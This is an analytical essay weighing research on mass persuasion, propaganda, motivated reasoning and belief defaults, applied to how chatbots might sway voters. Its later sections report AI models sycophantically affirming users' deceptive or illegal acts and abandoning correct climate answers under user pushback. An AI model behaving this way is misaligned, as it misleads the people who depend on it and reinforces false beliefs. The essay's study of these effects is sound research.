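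Kalla and Broockman explain this result by arguing that, by election day, voters have already heard most of the arguments they care to remember, and that the party label settles the choice for most of them. They don't attribute it to vigilance. If they are right, campaigns should do better where voters lack this guidance, and the pooled studies found that campaigns did persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where no party label separates the options. Campaigns also persuaded people many months before a general election. The average immediate effect of these early campaigns was about 3 percentage points, excluding one imprecise study, but it faded in both cases where researchers measured it again later.

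Campaigns can sometimes find voters who are easier to persuade. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to identify these voters. In one state, targeting them gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition.

These exceptions are consistent with Mercier's account, because plausibility checking gives little protection to people who have few relevant beliefs. But the exceptions limit what we can infer about AI from the zero effect. Taylor was choosing between two Democrats for mayor of Los Angeles and couldn't use party to decide, so her situation was more like a primary than a presidential election.

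Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, measured the effects of political advertisements on people who had certainly seen them. During the 2016 presidential campaign, they ran 59 experiments with 49 advertisements and 34,000 participants. A control group watched a car insurance advertisement. The political advertisements moved candidate ratings by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The effect on voting intentions was too small to distinguish from chance.

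A small average could hide large effects that cancel out, for instance if an advertisement attracted Democrats and repelled Republicans. Coppock and colleagues found little sign of this. Effects were similar across parties, for attacks and positive messages, and in competitive and safe states. Contrary to Kalla and Broockman's explanation, advertisements shown in the general election moved ratings slightly more than those shown in the primaries, though this difference could also be due to chance.

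Most of these experiments measure what people say in surveys. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) instead compared actual votes across precincts after showing advertisements more than 1.1 million times, and again found only a small effect.

In a university announcement, *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Coppock said that even effects this small could decide a close election. If 0.7% of a million voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 14,000 votes. Hewitt et al. (2024) add that campaigns can use experiments to find their most persuasive ads, which mainly helps those with enough money to show them widely.

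John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied televised advertising in elections from 2000 to 2018 and found much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races. Voters usually know less about candidates for lower offices, so this fits the pattern in the canvassing studies. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* quotes the three researchers conceding that there are "significant limitations" in what is known about televised advertising.

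### Products, propaganda and foreign accounts

Advertising also works less well than companies' spending on it might suggest. Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman (2021) estimated the returns to television advertising for 288 consumer brands. They found that spending a little more would have lost money for more than 80% of the brands, and that advertising as a whole paid for itself for only a third. These returns are hard to estimate, however, because sales vary for many other reasons. Randall Lewis and Justin Rao (2015) analysed 25 large experiments with online advertising and found that the typical margin of error was too wide to show whether a campaign was very profitable or a waste of money.

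Advertising can also be profitable without changing what anyone believes. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* quotes Mercier's explanation that many brands of toothpaste or milk are virtually identical, so shoppers lose nothing by choosing one because its advertisement appeals to them. The reviewer agrees that these shoppers aren't gullible, but points out that their behavior gives companies a chance to manipulate them. The same could happen when someone asks a chatbot to recommend a product and doesn't much care which one it names.

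Foreign influence campaigns have had less effect than many people feared. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed American Twitter users during the 2016 election and worked out which posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency could have reached them. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study was observational, so it can't rule out a small effect, and it covered only one platform.

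Mercier argues that even Nazi propaganda changed few minds. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) compared parts of Germany with better and worse radio reception and found that antisemitic broadcasts increased denunciations of Jews and attacks on them where antisemitism had been common for generations, but reduced both where it had been rare. Listeners judged the broadcasts by what they already believed, as Mercier would predict, but broadcasts that matched their beliefs made them more willing to act on those beliefs.

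The same study found that while the democratic government ran the radio, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with good reception. The effect reversed in the last competitive election, after Hitler became chancellor and the Nazis took over the broadcasts.

### Where mass media did persuade

Some of the best evidence against Mercier's view comes from partisan television. Fox News, a conservative American channel, began broadcasting in 1996 and reached about 20% of towns by 2000. Which towns had it was largely unrelated to local politics. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) compared 9,256 towns with and without the channel and found that it raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. That is about as small as the effect of an advertisement, but it is an average across whole towns, where most people didn't watch Fox News. Depending on how they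 measured the audience, they estimated that the channel persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican.

People watch a channel more when it has a lower number on their cable system. Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu (2017) used this to estimate that an extra two and a half minutes of Fox News a week raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among viewers who watched more because of the channel's number.

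Broockman and Kalla, who had found no effect of campaign contact, later ran an experiment on partisan television. They paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours a week of CNN, a rival channel, during September 2020. The viewers learned about events that Fox News had covered less, and some of their opinions changed. For example, they became more favourable to voting by mail. The viewers were committed partisans a few weeks before a presidential election, so they should have been very hard to persuade. But most of the effects had faded two months later, after most of the viewers had returned to their old viewing habits.

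Television can have larger effects where the government controls most of it. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national channel independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population couldn't receive it. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2011) estimated that access to NTV reduced the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points and raised the vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 percentage points.

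Some effects of state propaganda have lasted for decades. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) found, in surveys of Germans from 1996 and 2006, that people who had grown up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. They were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to hold extreme views. The effect was greatest in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914, so earlier beliefs mattered here too. But the regime reached these people as children, through school and the Hitler Youth as well as the radio, and few of them heard anyone openly contradict it.

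Mercier could reply that people have a reason to believe a channel or teacher they trust, so these effects don't show a lack of vigilance. That would defend his account of how people judge information, but not the claim that mass persuasion mostly fails, which the protection argument depends on.

### How small effects can add up to a large one

Experiments on campaigns usually measure the effect of one more message on people who have already heard many. That effect can be tiny even if all the messages together have had an enormous effect.

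Suppose someone starts with a support of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and gives this starting opinion as much weight as ten messages. They then hear 90 messages, each arguing for either 0 or 100, and settle on the weighted average. If the two sides send 45 messages each, support stays at 50. If one side sends all 90, it rises to

(10 × 50 + 90 × 100) / 100 = 95.

Now suppose a researcher adds one more message in favour:

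| Earlier messages | Support before | Effect of one more message |
|---|---|---|
| 45 for, 45 against | 50 | 0.5 points |
| 90 for, none against | 95 | 0.05 points |

The researcher would find almost no effect in the second case, although propaganda had already moved this person by 45 points. Real people don't give every message equal weight, and they may stop listening to a source that repeats itself. But the example shows why we can't use experiments in a country with two well-funded parties to predict what would happen if one of them stopped campaigning. In a competitive election, rival messages provide some of the protection that Mercier attributes to vigilance.

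A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a message completely changes the mind of one person in 200 and affects nobody else, the average effect is only 0.5 percentage points. Coppock and colleagues compared broad groups such as Democrats and Republicans, so they could have missed an effect this rare. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) similarly argues that many social media studies report no average effect without checking the groups that campaigns had targeted.

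### The 2023 forecast about AI

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier applied this evidence to generative AI in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), published less than a year after ChatGPT's release. They argued that fears about its effect on misinformation were overblown, responding to claims that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader. Most people see little misinformation, and those who want it can already find plenty, so people need not consume more just because more is produced. Propagandists could already make convincing fakes, and AI could also improve reliable news. Tailored messages had shown only limited effects, and they still had to reach the people they were meant for.

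Many experts disagreed at the time. According to 80,000 Hours, 1,400 experts, politicians and business leaders surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the greatest global risk of the next two years. Its interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said he was sceptical of the predictions about AI and that Mercier thought they were mostly nonsense.

Simon has since defended a similar view in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, written after the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. He accepts that chatbots can change opinions, including belief in conspiracy theories and worries about vaccines. He still expects their effect on elections to be limited, because political views are hard to change, people are sceptical of political messages, and persuaders must compete for attention. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments and news media will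 weaken trust in those institutions.

The doubts expressed in the forecast about tailoring have held up well. Simon notes that personalisation added little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Velez and colleagues found a very small effect after eight weeks of stealth persuasion, which also fits the forecast.

Competition for attention is a weaker reason for confidence. It limits posts and advertisements, which have to reach an audience, but voters like Taylor went to a chatbot themselves in 2026. The forecast was mainly about misinformation that people come across, and most of its evidence came from messages that didn't allow a back-and-forth. Simon replies that researchers paid the participants in the chatbot experiments, so people may not hold such long political conversations by choice.

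He also expects people to discount what chatbots tell them, as they already do with politicians and news outlets they distrust. This seems likely if a chatbot has a reputation for favouring the other side, but less likely if its users chose it and came to like it, since Fox News influenced people who chose to watch it. Someone who gets most of their political information from one such chatbot would also hear fewer of the rival messages that have kept campaign effects small.

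## False beliefs explained by what people want to believe

Mercier argues that people are hard to fool, yet millions believe that vaccines are dangerous, that fraud decided the 2020 American election or that a conspiracy lies behind some famous event. He told 80,000 Hours that all of these people have heard the correct version somewhere, so they have also rejected something true. Ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the beliefs remain puzzling because a vigilant listener who hears both versions ought to prefer the true one.

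According to the demand-side account, many of these people accept a false claim because they want to believe it, or because it justifies something they already want to do. They aren't trying to find out which version is true. Whoever supplies the claim gives them what they were looking for, and so doesn't have to overcome their resistance. If this is right, false beliefs can be common even though mass persuasion mostly fails.

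Mercier also thinks that some false claims spread because they seem plausible. For example, societies in many parts of the world have practised bloodletting, and he suggests that the idea of letting something bad out of the body makes intuitive sense.

### Beliefs that people rarely act on

Sperber distinguishes intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. Intuitive beliefs come from perception and simple inference, and people use them automatically when they reason and act. Someone who sees rain, for example, takes an umbrella. People hold a reflective belief because they have some reason to think it true, such as a teacher's word, and they may only half understand it. A student can sincerely believe that mass is a form of energy without treating a brick any differently. Reflective beliefs may be true, and some guide action, but people don't act on them automatically.

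In 2016 a rumour spread online that associates of Hillary Clinton, the Democratic presidential candidate, were running a child sex ring from a Washington pizzeria. In a Public Policy Polling survey that December, 9% of American voters said they thought Clinton was connected to the ring, which would be more than ten million people. One man, Edgar Maddison Welch, took a rifle to the restaurant to free the children and found none. In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier contrasts Welch with a believer who left the restaurant a one-star review. Almost anyone who had seen captive children there would have called the police.

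Mercier makes a similar point about conspiracies. An employee who sees the boss shredding documents has first-hand evidence of wrongdoing and tends to keep quiet out of fear. People who say the CIA organised the September 11 attacks describe an all-powerful and murderous agency, yet they say so in public and don't seem afraid of it. Religious belief can also have less influence on behaviour than its content suggests. In Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, notes that under Christian doctrine more than two billion people are supposed to spread the faith, but only a tiny fraction do. He thinks those who do are mostly responding to the status and trust their community gives them in return.

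People may already allow for this when they judge each other. Westra (2023) argues in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* that everyday talk about beliefs uses two concepts. One tracks what somebody takes to be true, which helps predict what they will do. The other is about their social identity.

However, inaction is weak evidence about what someone believes. Smokers know, on good evidence, that smoking kills, and they still smoke. Some of the 9% probably never believed the rumour and took the chance to insult a politician. The distinction also offers limited reassurance about harm, because a single believer with a rifle can endanger everyone in a restaurant.

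### What a false belief can be worth

Beliefs that don't guide action do little harm to the people who hold them, but the demand-side account must also explain why people want such beliefs. In *Socially adaptive belief* (2020), Williams argues that people unconsciously form some beliefs according to how others will react. Friends and allies often reward unfounded beliefs and punish reasonable ones.

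Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022) describes two kinds of socially adaptive belief. People are biased towards beliefs they would benefit from spreading, such as a flattering view of themselves or a hostile view of a rival group, and towards beliefs that display their loyalty. On this view, people who hold such beliefs are "neither stupid nor gullible", because they are responding sensibly to the rewards around them.

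A rough calculation shows why politics should produce so many of these beliefs. Suppose a false belief leads someone to vote for a policy that would leave them $10,000 worse off, and one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. The expected loss from that vote is

$10,000 / 10,000,000 = $0.001,

or a tenth of a cent. Falling out with friends over politics is far worse than that. A false belief about the brakes of one's own car has no such excuse, so the account predicts far fewer errors there.

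Pretending to hold a belief could bring the same social rewards as sincerely holding it, but Williams (2022) argues in *The marketplace of rationalizations* that pretending takes constant effort and risks exposure. Pretending would keep a person's private beliefs accurate, though accuracy has little benefit when the belief concerns something they can't influence.

### A market for justifications

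Nobody can simply decide to believe something. You couldn't pay a person to believe that two and two make five. People who want to hold a belief have to find reasons that seem to support it. Williams calls this limit the rationalization constraint. He cites evidence that people flatter themselves less about traits that can be tested objectively, and that they give up a preferred opinion once the evidence against it becomes overwhelming. He guesses that the constraint exists because people have to be able to defend their beliefs in an argument.

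Someone who wants to deny having a drug problem usually has to come up with the excuses alone. But when many people want to hold the same belief, others can specialise in supplying reasons for it. Williams calls the result a marketplace of rationalizations. Its producers include newspapers, broadcasters and bloggers. In return, they get subscriptions, attention they can sell to advertisers, and prestige. Followers and their admiration are often enough to keep an unpaid partisan blogger writing.

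Demand for justifications rises when something threatens a belief people want to keep. A new revelation about a country's past crimes, for example, makes its nationalists keener to hear a good answer, so writers who can provide one gain more attention. Producing one takes skill, and Williams compares the work to that of a defence lawyer, who selects whatever helps the client. Most of it involves few outright falsehoods, because a claim the audience knows to be false can't justify anything. Newspapers, for instance, can favour one side through their choice of stories even if each story is accurate. Riccardo Puglisi and James Snyder (2011) found that American newspapers with mostly Democratic readers gave more coverage to Republican scandals, while those with mostly Republican readers gave more to Democratic scandals.

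Williams describes his article as speculative, but there is good evidence that audiences influence what the media produce. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2010) found that the political slant of American newspapers followed the politics of their readers. After accounting for readers and location, two papers with the same owner were no more similar in slant than two chosen at random.

The Fox News studies are a problem for an account based on demand alone, because the channel won votes for the Republicans in towns that got it, though demand for Republican arguments must have been similar in towns that didn't. Williams accepts that partisan media probably increase polarization as well as respond to it.

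### Motivated reasoning or different starting points?

The demand-side account depends on motivated reasoning, in which a wish to reach a conclusion biases how people search for and judge evidence. Supporters of different parties disagree about facts, including facts that are easy to look up. In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, Williams (2023) argues that party loyalty biases their thinking, but he grants that much of the usual evidence doesn't show this, because supporters of different parties also encounter different information, trust different sources and start from different beliefs.

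Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far these differences can go. Suppose a newspaper reports that a minister took a bribe. Ann and Ben both think the paper would print the story with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Ann, who has no view of the minister, starts at 50%. Ben has admired the minister for years and starts at 10%. After reading the story,

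Ann: (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 80%

Ben: (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 31%.

Ben still thinks the minister is probably innocent, though he gave the story the same weight as Ann did. If he also distrusts the paper, and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that it would print a false story of this kind, he ends up with only a 13% probability that the minister is guilty. To Ann, he looks like a partisan who refuses to accept the facts.

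Ben's distrust might be sensible too. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that people who care only about accuracy can still trust members of their own party more, because they infer that those members are more likely to be right. Kim, Park and Young (2020) argue that someone with a strong prior belief can rationally keep it by finding another explanation for surprising news. They propose that finding such an explanation involves more thought about the other person's mind than dismissing the news does, and they review brain research that might help distinguish the two.

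The same ambiguity affects a famous experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues. They gave participants the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

In one experiment, some participants saw figures on whether a cream worked. Of the people who used it, 75% improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. This was easy to miss because the largest number shown, 223, was the number of users who improved. Participants who were good with numbers were more likely to get the right answer. Other participants saw the same figures presented as evidence about whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. In this version, people who were good with numbers did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, so skill with numbers increased the political divide.

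Kahan concludes that people use their numerical skill to protect their group's beliefs. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* examines how they would do this. Another possible explanation is that people recalculate when a result surprises them and stop when it looks right. Someone who sincerely believed that gun bans work would then check the table more carefully when it seemed to show that they don't, even with no wish to protect their group's beliefs.

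Random assignment can avoid this problem by giving people a loyalty without giving them different knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes such an experiment by Tyler Hubeny and colleagues (2026). The researchers gave more than 600 Americans a fake personality test, then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants judged whether statements were true, including one that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. They were more likely to accept statements that favoured their own team and to reject those that didn't.

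This experiment is the best evidence here that motives can bias judgement, since the teams should have been equally knowledgeable about both countries. In signal detection theory, this means team membership changed the criterion for accepting a claim. But the experiment can't show how much of the disagreement between real parties comes from motives. Real partisans have stronger loyalties than someone who joined Team Spain minutes earlier, and they have spent decades receiving different information.

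Other evidence suggests that partisans sometimes accept bad news about their own party. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, studied Partygate, the scandal over gatherings at the British prime minister's office during Covid restrictions. A video came out unexpectedly while a national survey was under way, and even supporters of the governing party then rated the government's performance lower. Onishi concludes that motivated reasoning is less likely when evidence clearly shows serious misconduct and who was responsible. Both ordinary updating and the rationalization constraint would produce this result, the latter because a video leaves supporters with few excuses.

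### What could count against the account

The demand-side account can explain almost any outcome. On this account, people accept a false claim because they want to believe it and reject one because they are vigilant. If they don't act on a false belief, the belief is reflective, and if they do, they wanted to act that way anyway. If they finally change their minds, the evidence must have become too strong to explain away. An explanation that fits every outcome gives no reason to expect one over another, so it can't support a forecast about AI.

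Researchers can test this account by measuring what people want before presenting the claim, then checking whether the wish predicts acceptance among people with the same knowledge, as it did in the experiment with Team Spain. They could also change the rewards. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) paid Americans for correct answers to factual questions about politics, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank sharply. People who were simply mistaken would have had no better answer to give for money, so at least some of the gap had come from people supporting their side in the survey.

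People's willingness to give up money to avoid information is also hard to explain as error. Jeremy Frimer and colleagues (2017) found that most people on both sides of the same-sex marriage debate gave up a chance to win money to avoid hearing from the other side. Someone who wanted accurate beliefs might expect to learn little from opponents, but would turn down the chance only if the time or annoyance of a few minutes' reading mattered more than the money. Williams also cites evidence that partisans who accept a fact-checker's correction support their candidate as much as before, which suggests that the false claim was never the reason for their support.

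The wish to believe explains some cases poorly. Fraud victims often had no wish to believe the claim that ruined them. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that chatbots can make people less certain of a conspiracy theory by addressing the particular theory they believe. This is hard to explain if people hold such theories only because they want to. It seems most likely that people hold false beliefs for several reasons, and that the wish to believe matters most where an error does the believer no harm and the belief pleases their friends.

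### When justifications become cheap

If demand limits how many people hold a false belief, producing more false claims should change little. The 2023 forecast by Simon, Altay and Mercier relied partly on this reasoning. It works best for popular beliefs. For example, people looking for reasons to dislike the Democrats could find more than they could read long before ChatGPT.

The rationalization constraint, that people can believe what they want only if they can justify it, makes the supply of justifications matter more, but how much depends on how good a justification has to be. Mercier thinks people examine a justification only superficially when they have already reached the conclusion. In that case poor reasons would be enough, and those have always been easy to find. If Williams is right that people need reasons they can defend in an argument, good ones have been scarce, and a machine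 that can write a competent case for almost any conclusion removes a limit on what people can justify believing. It can argue against the conclusion just as easily, but a person who wants to keep a belief may not ask it to.

Lower production costs should most affect beliefs that few people want to hold. Suppose an article costs $400 of a writer's time and earns two cents per reader. The writer needs 20,000 readers to break even, so only someone seeking admiration would write for a smaller audience. If a machine can produce the article for two cents, one reader is enough, and even a person who wants to deny their own drug problem can get help coming up with excuses.

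There is already evidence of this in private quarrels, where no newspaper would have supplied a justification. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed real conflicts from their own lives, a single conversation with an overly agreeable model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. It also made them more eager to use the model again, which gives developers a commercial reason to supply what people want to hear. Most people in a quarrel presumably want to be right, so these results fit the demand-side account. But supply also had an effect, because participants who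 talked to a less agreeable model ended up less sure they were right.

Users can sometimes get a chatbot to justify what they want to believe by insisting. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a UNESCO and University College London report in which researchers objected to 15 models' correct answers about climate change. All 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth then tried similar pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, and only one of the three gave way. A user who wants agreement may therefore have to choose a chatbot that gives way, much as partisans choose a newspaper that shares their views.

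Reputation remains scarce even when text is easy to produce. Williams argues that people mainly look for a source known for good justifications, because they can't judge each justification before reading it. Unknown accounts posting thousands of articles would have no such reputation. A popular chatbot already has one, and if its users regard it as neutral, they value its agreement more than an openly partisan commentator's.

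Researchers at the University of Michigan reported in 2026 that people discount an AI that disagrees with them. We would expect this if people use AI to justify what they already think. But we would also expect it if people check plausibility, since Ben would discount a chatbot's report about the minister for the same reasons he discounted the newspaper's.

People may discount a human opponent even more. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. Participants who thought they were talking to a person argued back, which led them to come up with more reasons for their original opinion. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI can't be persuaded, which makes arguing with it seem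 pointless. Telling participants that the AI could change its mind made them argue more and reduced its persuasive advantage. People's efforts to justify a belief therefore help protect it in an ordinary argument, and they seem to make less of that effort against an AI.

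## The opposing view that people believe by default

The demand-side account explains many false beliefs while keeping the idea that people check what they hear. Some psychologists doubt that people check most of it. Daniel Gilbert argues that understanding a statement involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes further effort. Timothy Levine, who studies deception, argues that people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. The two theories rest on different evidence, and Levine's could be right even if Gilbert's is wrong.

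### Gilbert's theory that understanding is believing

Descartes thought that people can consider an idea first and then decide whether to believe it. Spinoza thought that people accept every idea as they understand it and can only reject it afterwards. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare these views to two ways of labelling library books. A Cartesian librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so a book without a tag is one that nobody has read yet. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction. This saves work if most of the books are nonfiction, but a new novel will be mistaken for nonfiction until someone reads it.

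Both librarians give the same answers once they have read everything, so Gilbert and colleagues interrupted people before they could finish. They showed 35 students statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", presented as translations from Hopi. The foreign words were invented, so the students couldn't judge the statements from what they already knew. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone sounded less than a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end, they said which statements had been true.

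| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True statements identified correctly | 55% | 58% |
| False statements identified correctly | 55% | 35% |

Interruption affected only the false statements, as Spinoza's view predicts. The students had apparently accepted each statement on reading it, and the tone kept them from going back to mark the false ones.

A second experiment tested whether people can avoid this by being suspicious from the start. Women watched videos of smiling men and learned which men were only pretending to be happy. Interrupting the women reduced correct identification of the false smiles from 65% to 35% but did not reduce it for the genuine ones. Telling them that a smile was false before they saw it made no difference. In a third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. They correctly judged false statements about glarks 76%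 of the time if they had speed-read them a few seconds earlier, and 83% of the time if they hadn't.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, tested whether such errors affect decisions. People read crime reports in which the colour of the text showed which statements were false. The false statements made one crime seem worse and another seem more excusable. Some readers also had to watch for the digit 5 in strings of numbers. They then recommended prison terms of up to 20 years, and Read the Sequences' *Do We Believe Everything We’re Told?*, an essay on human reasoning, gives the averages:

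| | False statements made the crime worse | False statements excused it |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted readers | 11.15 years | 5.83 years |
| Other readers | 7.03 years | 6.03 years |

Statements that the text had marked as false led distracted readers to nearly double the prison sentence they recommended. Mercier predicts the opposite, because he expects people to ignore a message when they are too distracted to evaluate it.

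### Where Gilbert's effect disappears

Sperber and colleagues reply that these experiments gave people no reason to care whether the statements were true. Nothing follows from learning that a twyrin is not a doctor. Someone who overhears a comment about a sport they don't follow won't spend effort deciding whether to believe it. If they had to guess, they might guess it was true, simply because somebody asserted it.

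Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov (2005) tested Gilbert's effect with statements that are informative even when false. For example, if it is false that Patrick is a good father, he is probably a bad one. The effect disappeared for these statements.

Whether people believe by default also depends on what they already know. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, repeated the first experiment with real claims. Almost everyone knew that some were false, such as "Soft soap is edible", but people were unsure about others, such as "Toothpaste contains sulphur". When people knew little about a false claim, a distracting tone reduced correct answers from 55% to 45%, much as Gilbert would expect. When a false claim conflicted with firm knowledge, the tone reduced correct answers only from 83% to 79%, a difference that could be due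 to chance.

Another of their experiments suggests that this check is automatic. Thirty-two students read short sentences one word at a time and judged whether the last word was spelled correctly, a task that did not depend on whether the sentence was true. Yet they took longer to confirm a correct spelling when the sentence was false (893 milliseconds) than when it was true (744 milliseconds). The false sentences seem to have prompted a "no" that interfered with the "yes" the task required. This is good evidence that people check plausibility, and it shows that they can do so without much effort.

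Guessing could explain part of Gilbert's result as well. Suppose people remember the label for half of the statements they read, whether it was "true" or "false", and guess "true" nine times out of ten when they have forgotten it. They will get

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95% of the true statements right and

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of the false ones.

Now suppose distraction reduces memory for both labels to a fifth. Correct answers fall only to 92% for true statements but to 28% for false ones. Distraction seems to have harmed memory only for the false statements, although it harmed memory for both equally.

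Gilbert and colleagues anticipated this objection. When they tested students on statements they had never seen, the students wrongly answered "false" more often than they wrongly answered "true". If the students had been guessing after an interruption, they might also have answered more slowly, but they did not. But people may guess differently about a statement they recognise, because they know somebody presented it to them.

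In *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, Nadarevic and Bell (2024) showed 208 people 60 claims about invented brands, most of them with a badge marking the claim as true or false. They used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. If the mind tags only falsehoods, people should remember a claim marked true the same way as an unchecked one, and so remember the "false" badges better. Participants remembered both badges equally well, whether most of the claims were true or most were false.

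Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) found in *The Power of the Truth Bias* that false statements can influence people who aren't distracted. They had 74 students listen to crime reports read by two speakers, after telling the students that everything one of the speakers said was false. The false statements still changed how severely the students judged the criminals, by 0.48 SD among those with a distracting task and 0.57 SD among those without one. This challenges Gilbert's theory, which gives distraction a central role, and the view that a clear warning and full attention are enough to protect people.

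Pantazi and colleagues also found that the bias was weaker when they presented the statements as a list, as many of Gilbert's critics had done. In a connected story, each statement helps people understand the next, so the earlier statement is harder to discard. A chatbot's answer usually resembles a connected story more than a list.

Gilbert's theory still has defenders. *Belief*, a philosophical paper, argues that information accepted under distraction acts like a real belief because people draw conclusions from it. That would explain the prison sentences. But the claim that people accept everything they understand is hard to reconcile with Richter's spelling experiment. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that false information can influence people who know it is false when they have little knowledge of their own to check it against.

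### Levine's truth-default theory

Levine's theory is about how people treat each other and doesn't cover the first second of understanding a sentence. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, he says that people are usually honest unless they have a reason to deceive, and that listeners usually believe them unless something triggers suspicion. Until then, it doesn't occur to listeners to ask whether the speaker is honest. Levine thinks people could hardly communicate otherwise, because assessing every piece of information would be "an unthinkable burden".

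The experiments that count against Gilbert do little to undermine this theory. Someone who instantly rejects the idea of eating soap may still never wonder whether a pleasant stranger is lying about where he works. The theories also differ about warnings. In Gilbert's second experiment, women who were interrupted were no better at rejecting a false smile when they knew in advance that it was false. In Levine's theory, a warning can make people stop presuming honesty.

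Much of the support for a truth-default comes from research on lie detection. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) pooled experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying, without special equipment or training. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They believed 61% of the truths and 53% of the lies, so they leaned towards belief and could barely tell the two apart.

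These experiments typically used equal numbers of truths and lies, whereas most everyday messages are honest. If h is the honest share and people's success rates stay the same, their overall accuracy is

0.61h + 0.47(1 − h).

Someone who believes everything is right about every honest message and wrong about every lie, so their accuracy is simply h.

| Honest messages | Accuracy of judging each message | Accuracy of trusting everyone |
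|---|---|---|
| 25% | 51% | 25% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 75% | 58% | 75% |
| 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 61% | 99% |

Trusting everyone is more accurate than trying to spot lies once more than about 55% of messages are honest. If nine out of ten are honest, someone who tries to spot the lies will be wrong four times as often as someone who trusts everyone. People would probably become less suspicious as the share of honest messages rose, which would narrow the gap.

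Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but believing a lie may do far more harm than rejecting a truth. Suppose, as before, that believing a true message gains the listener 1 and believing a false one loses 5. When 90% of messages are honest, trusting everyone still does better than judging each message, with an average gain of 0.40 per message compared with 0.28. When 80% are honest, both approaches lose, but judging each message loses less.

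The hypothetical check in the earlier example caught half the lies, about as many as people caught in these experiments. But it wrongly rejected only 10% of the truths, while people rejected 39%. If vigilance consisted only of judging a stranger's honesty on the spot, it would be too inaccurate to do what the evolutionary argument requires.

### How vigilance theorists reply

Sperber and colleagues accept that people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, but reply that vigilance mainly uses other information, such as the speaker's record and motives. Psychologists usually show participants a stranger talking about something the participants can't check, which removes most of that information. Sperber and colleagues therefore want research on how people adjust their trust to the speaker, the topic and the situation. Michaelian answers that they are assuming what they need to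 prove. He thinks they have shown that people watch for deception, but not that people often catch it.

People who believe a lie at first may discover it later. Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked 202 people to recall a lie they had discovered and how they discovered it. Most had relied on other people, physical evidence or a confession, often days or months afterwards, and very few had relied on the liar's behaviour alone. These answers can't show what share of lies people eventually discover, because people can't report the lies they still believe.

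The discovery may also come too late. A voter who learns in December that a chatbot misled her in November can't change her vote.

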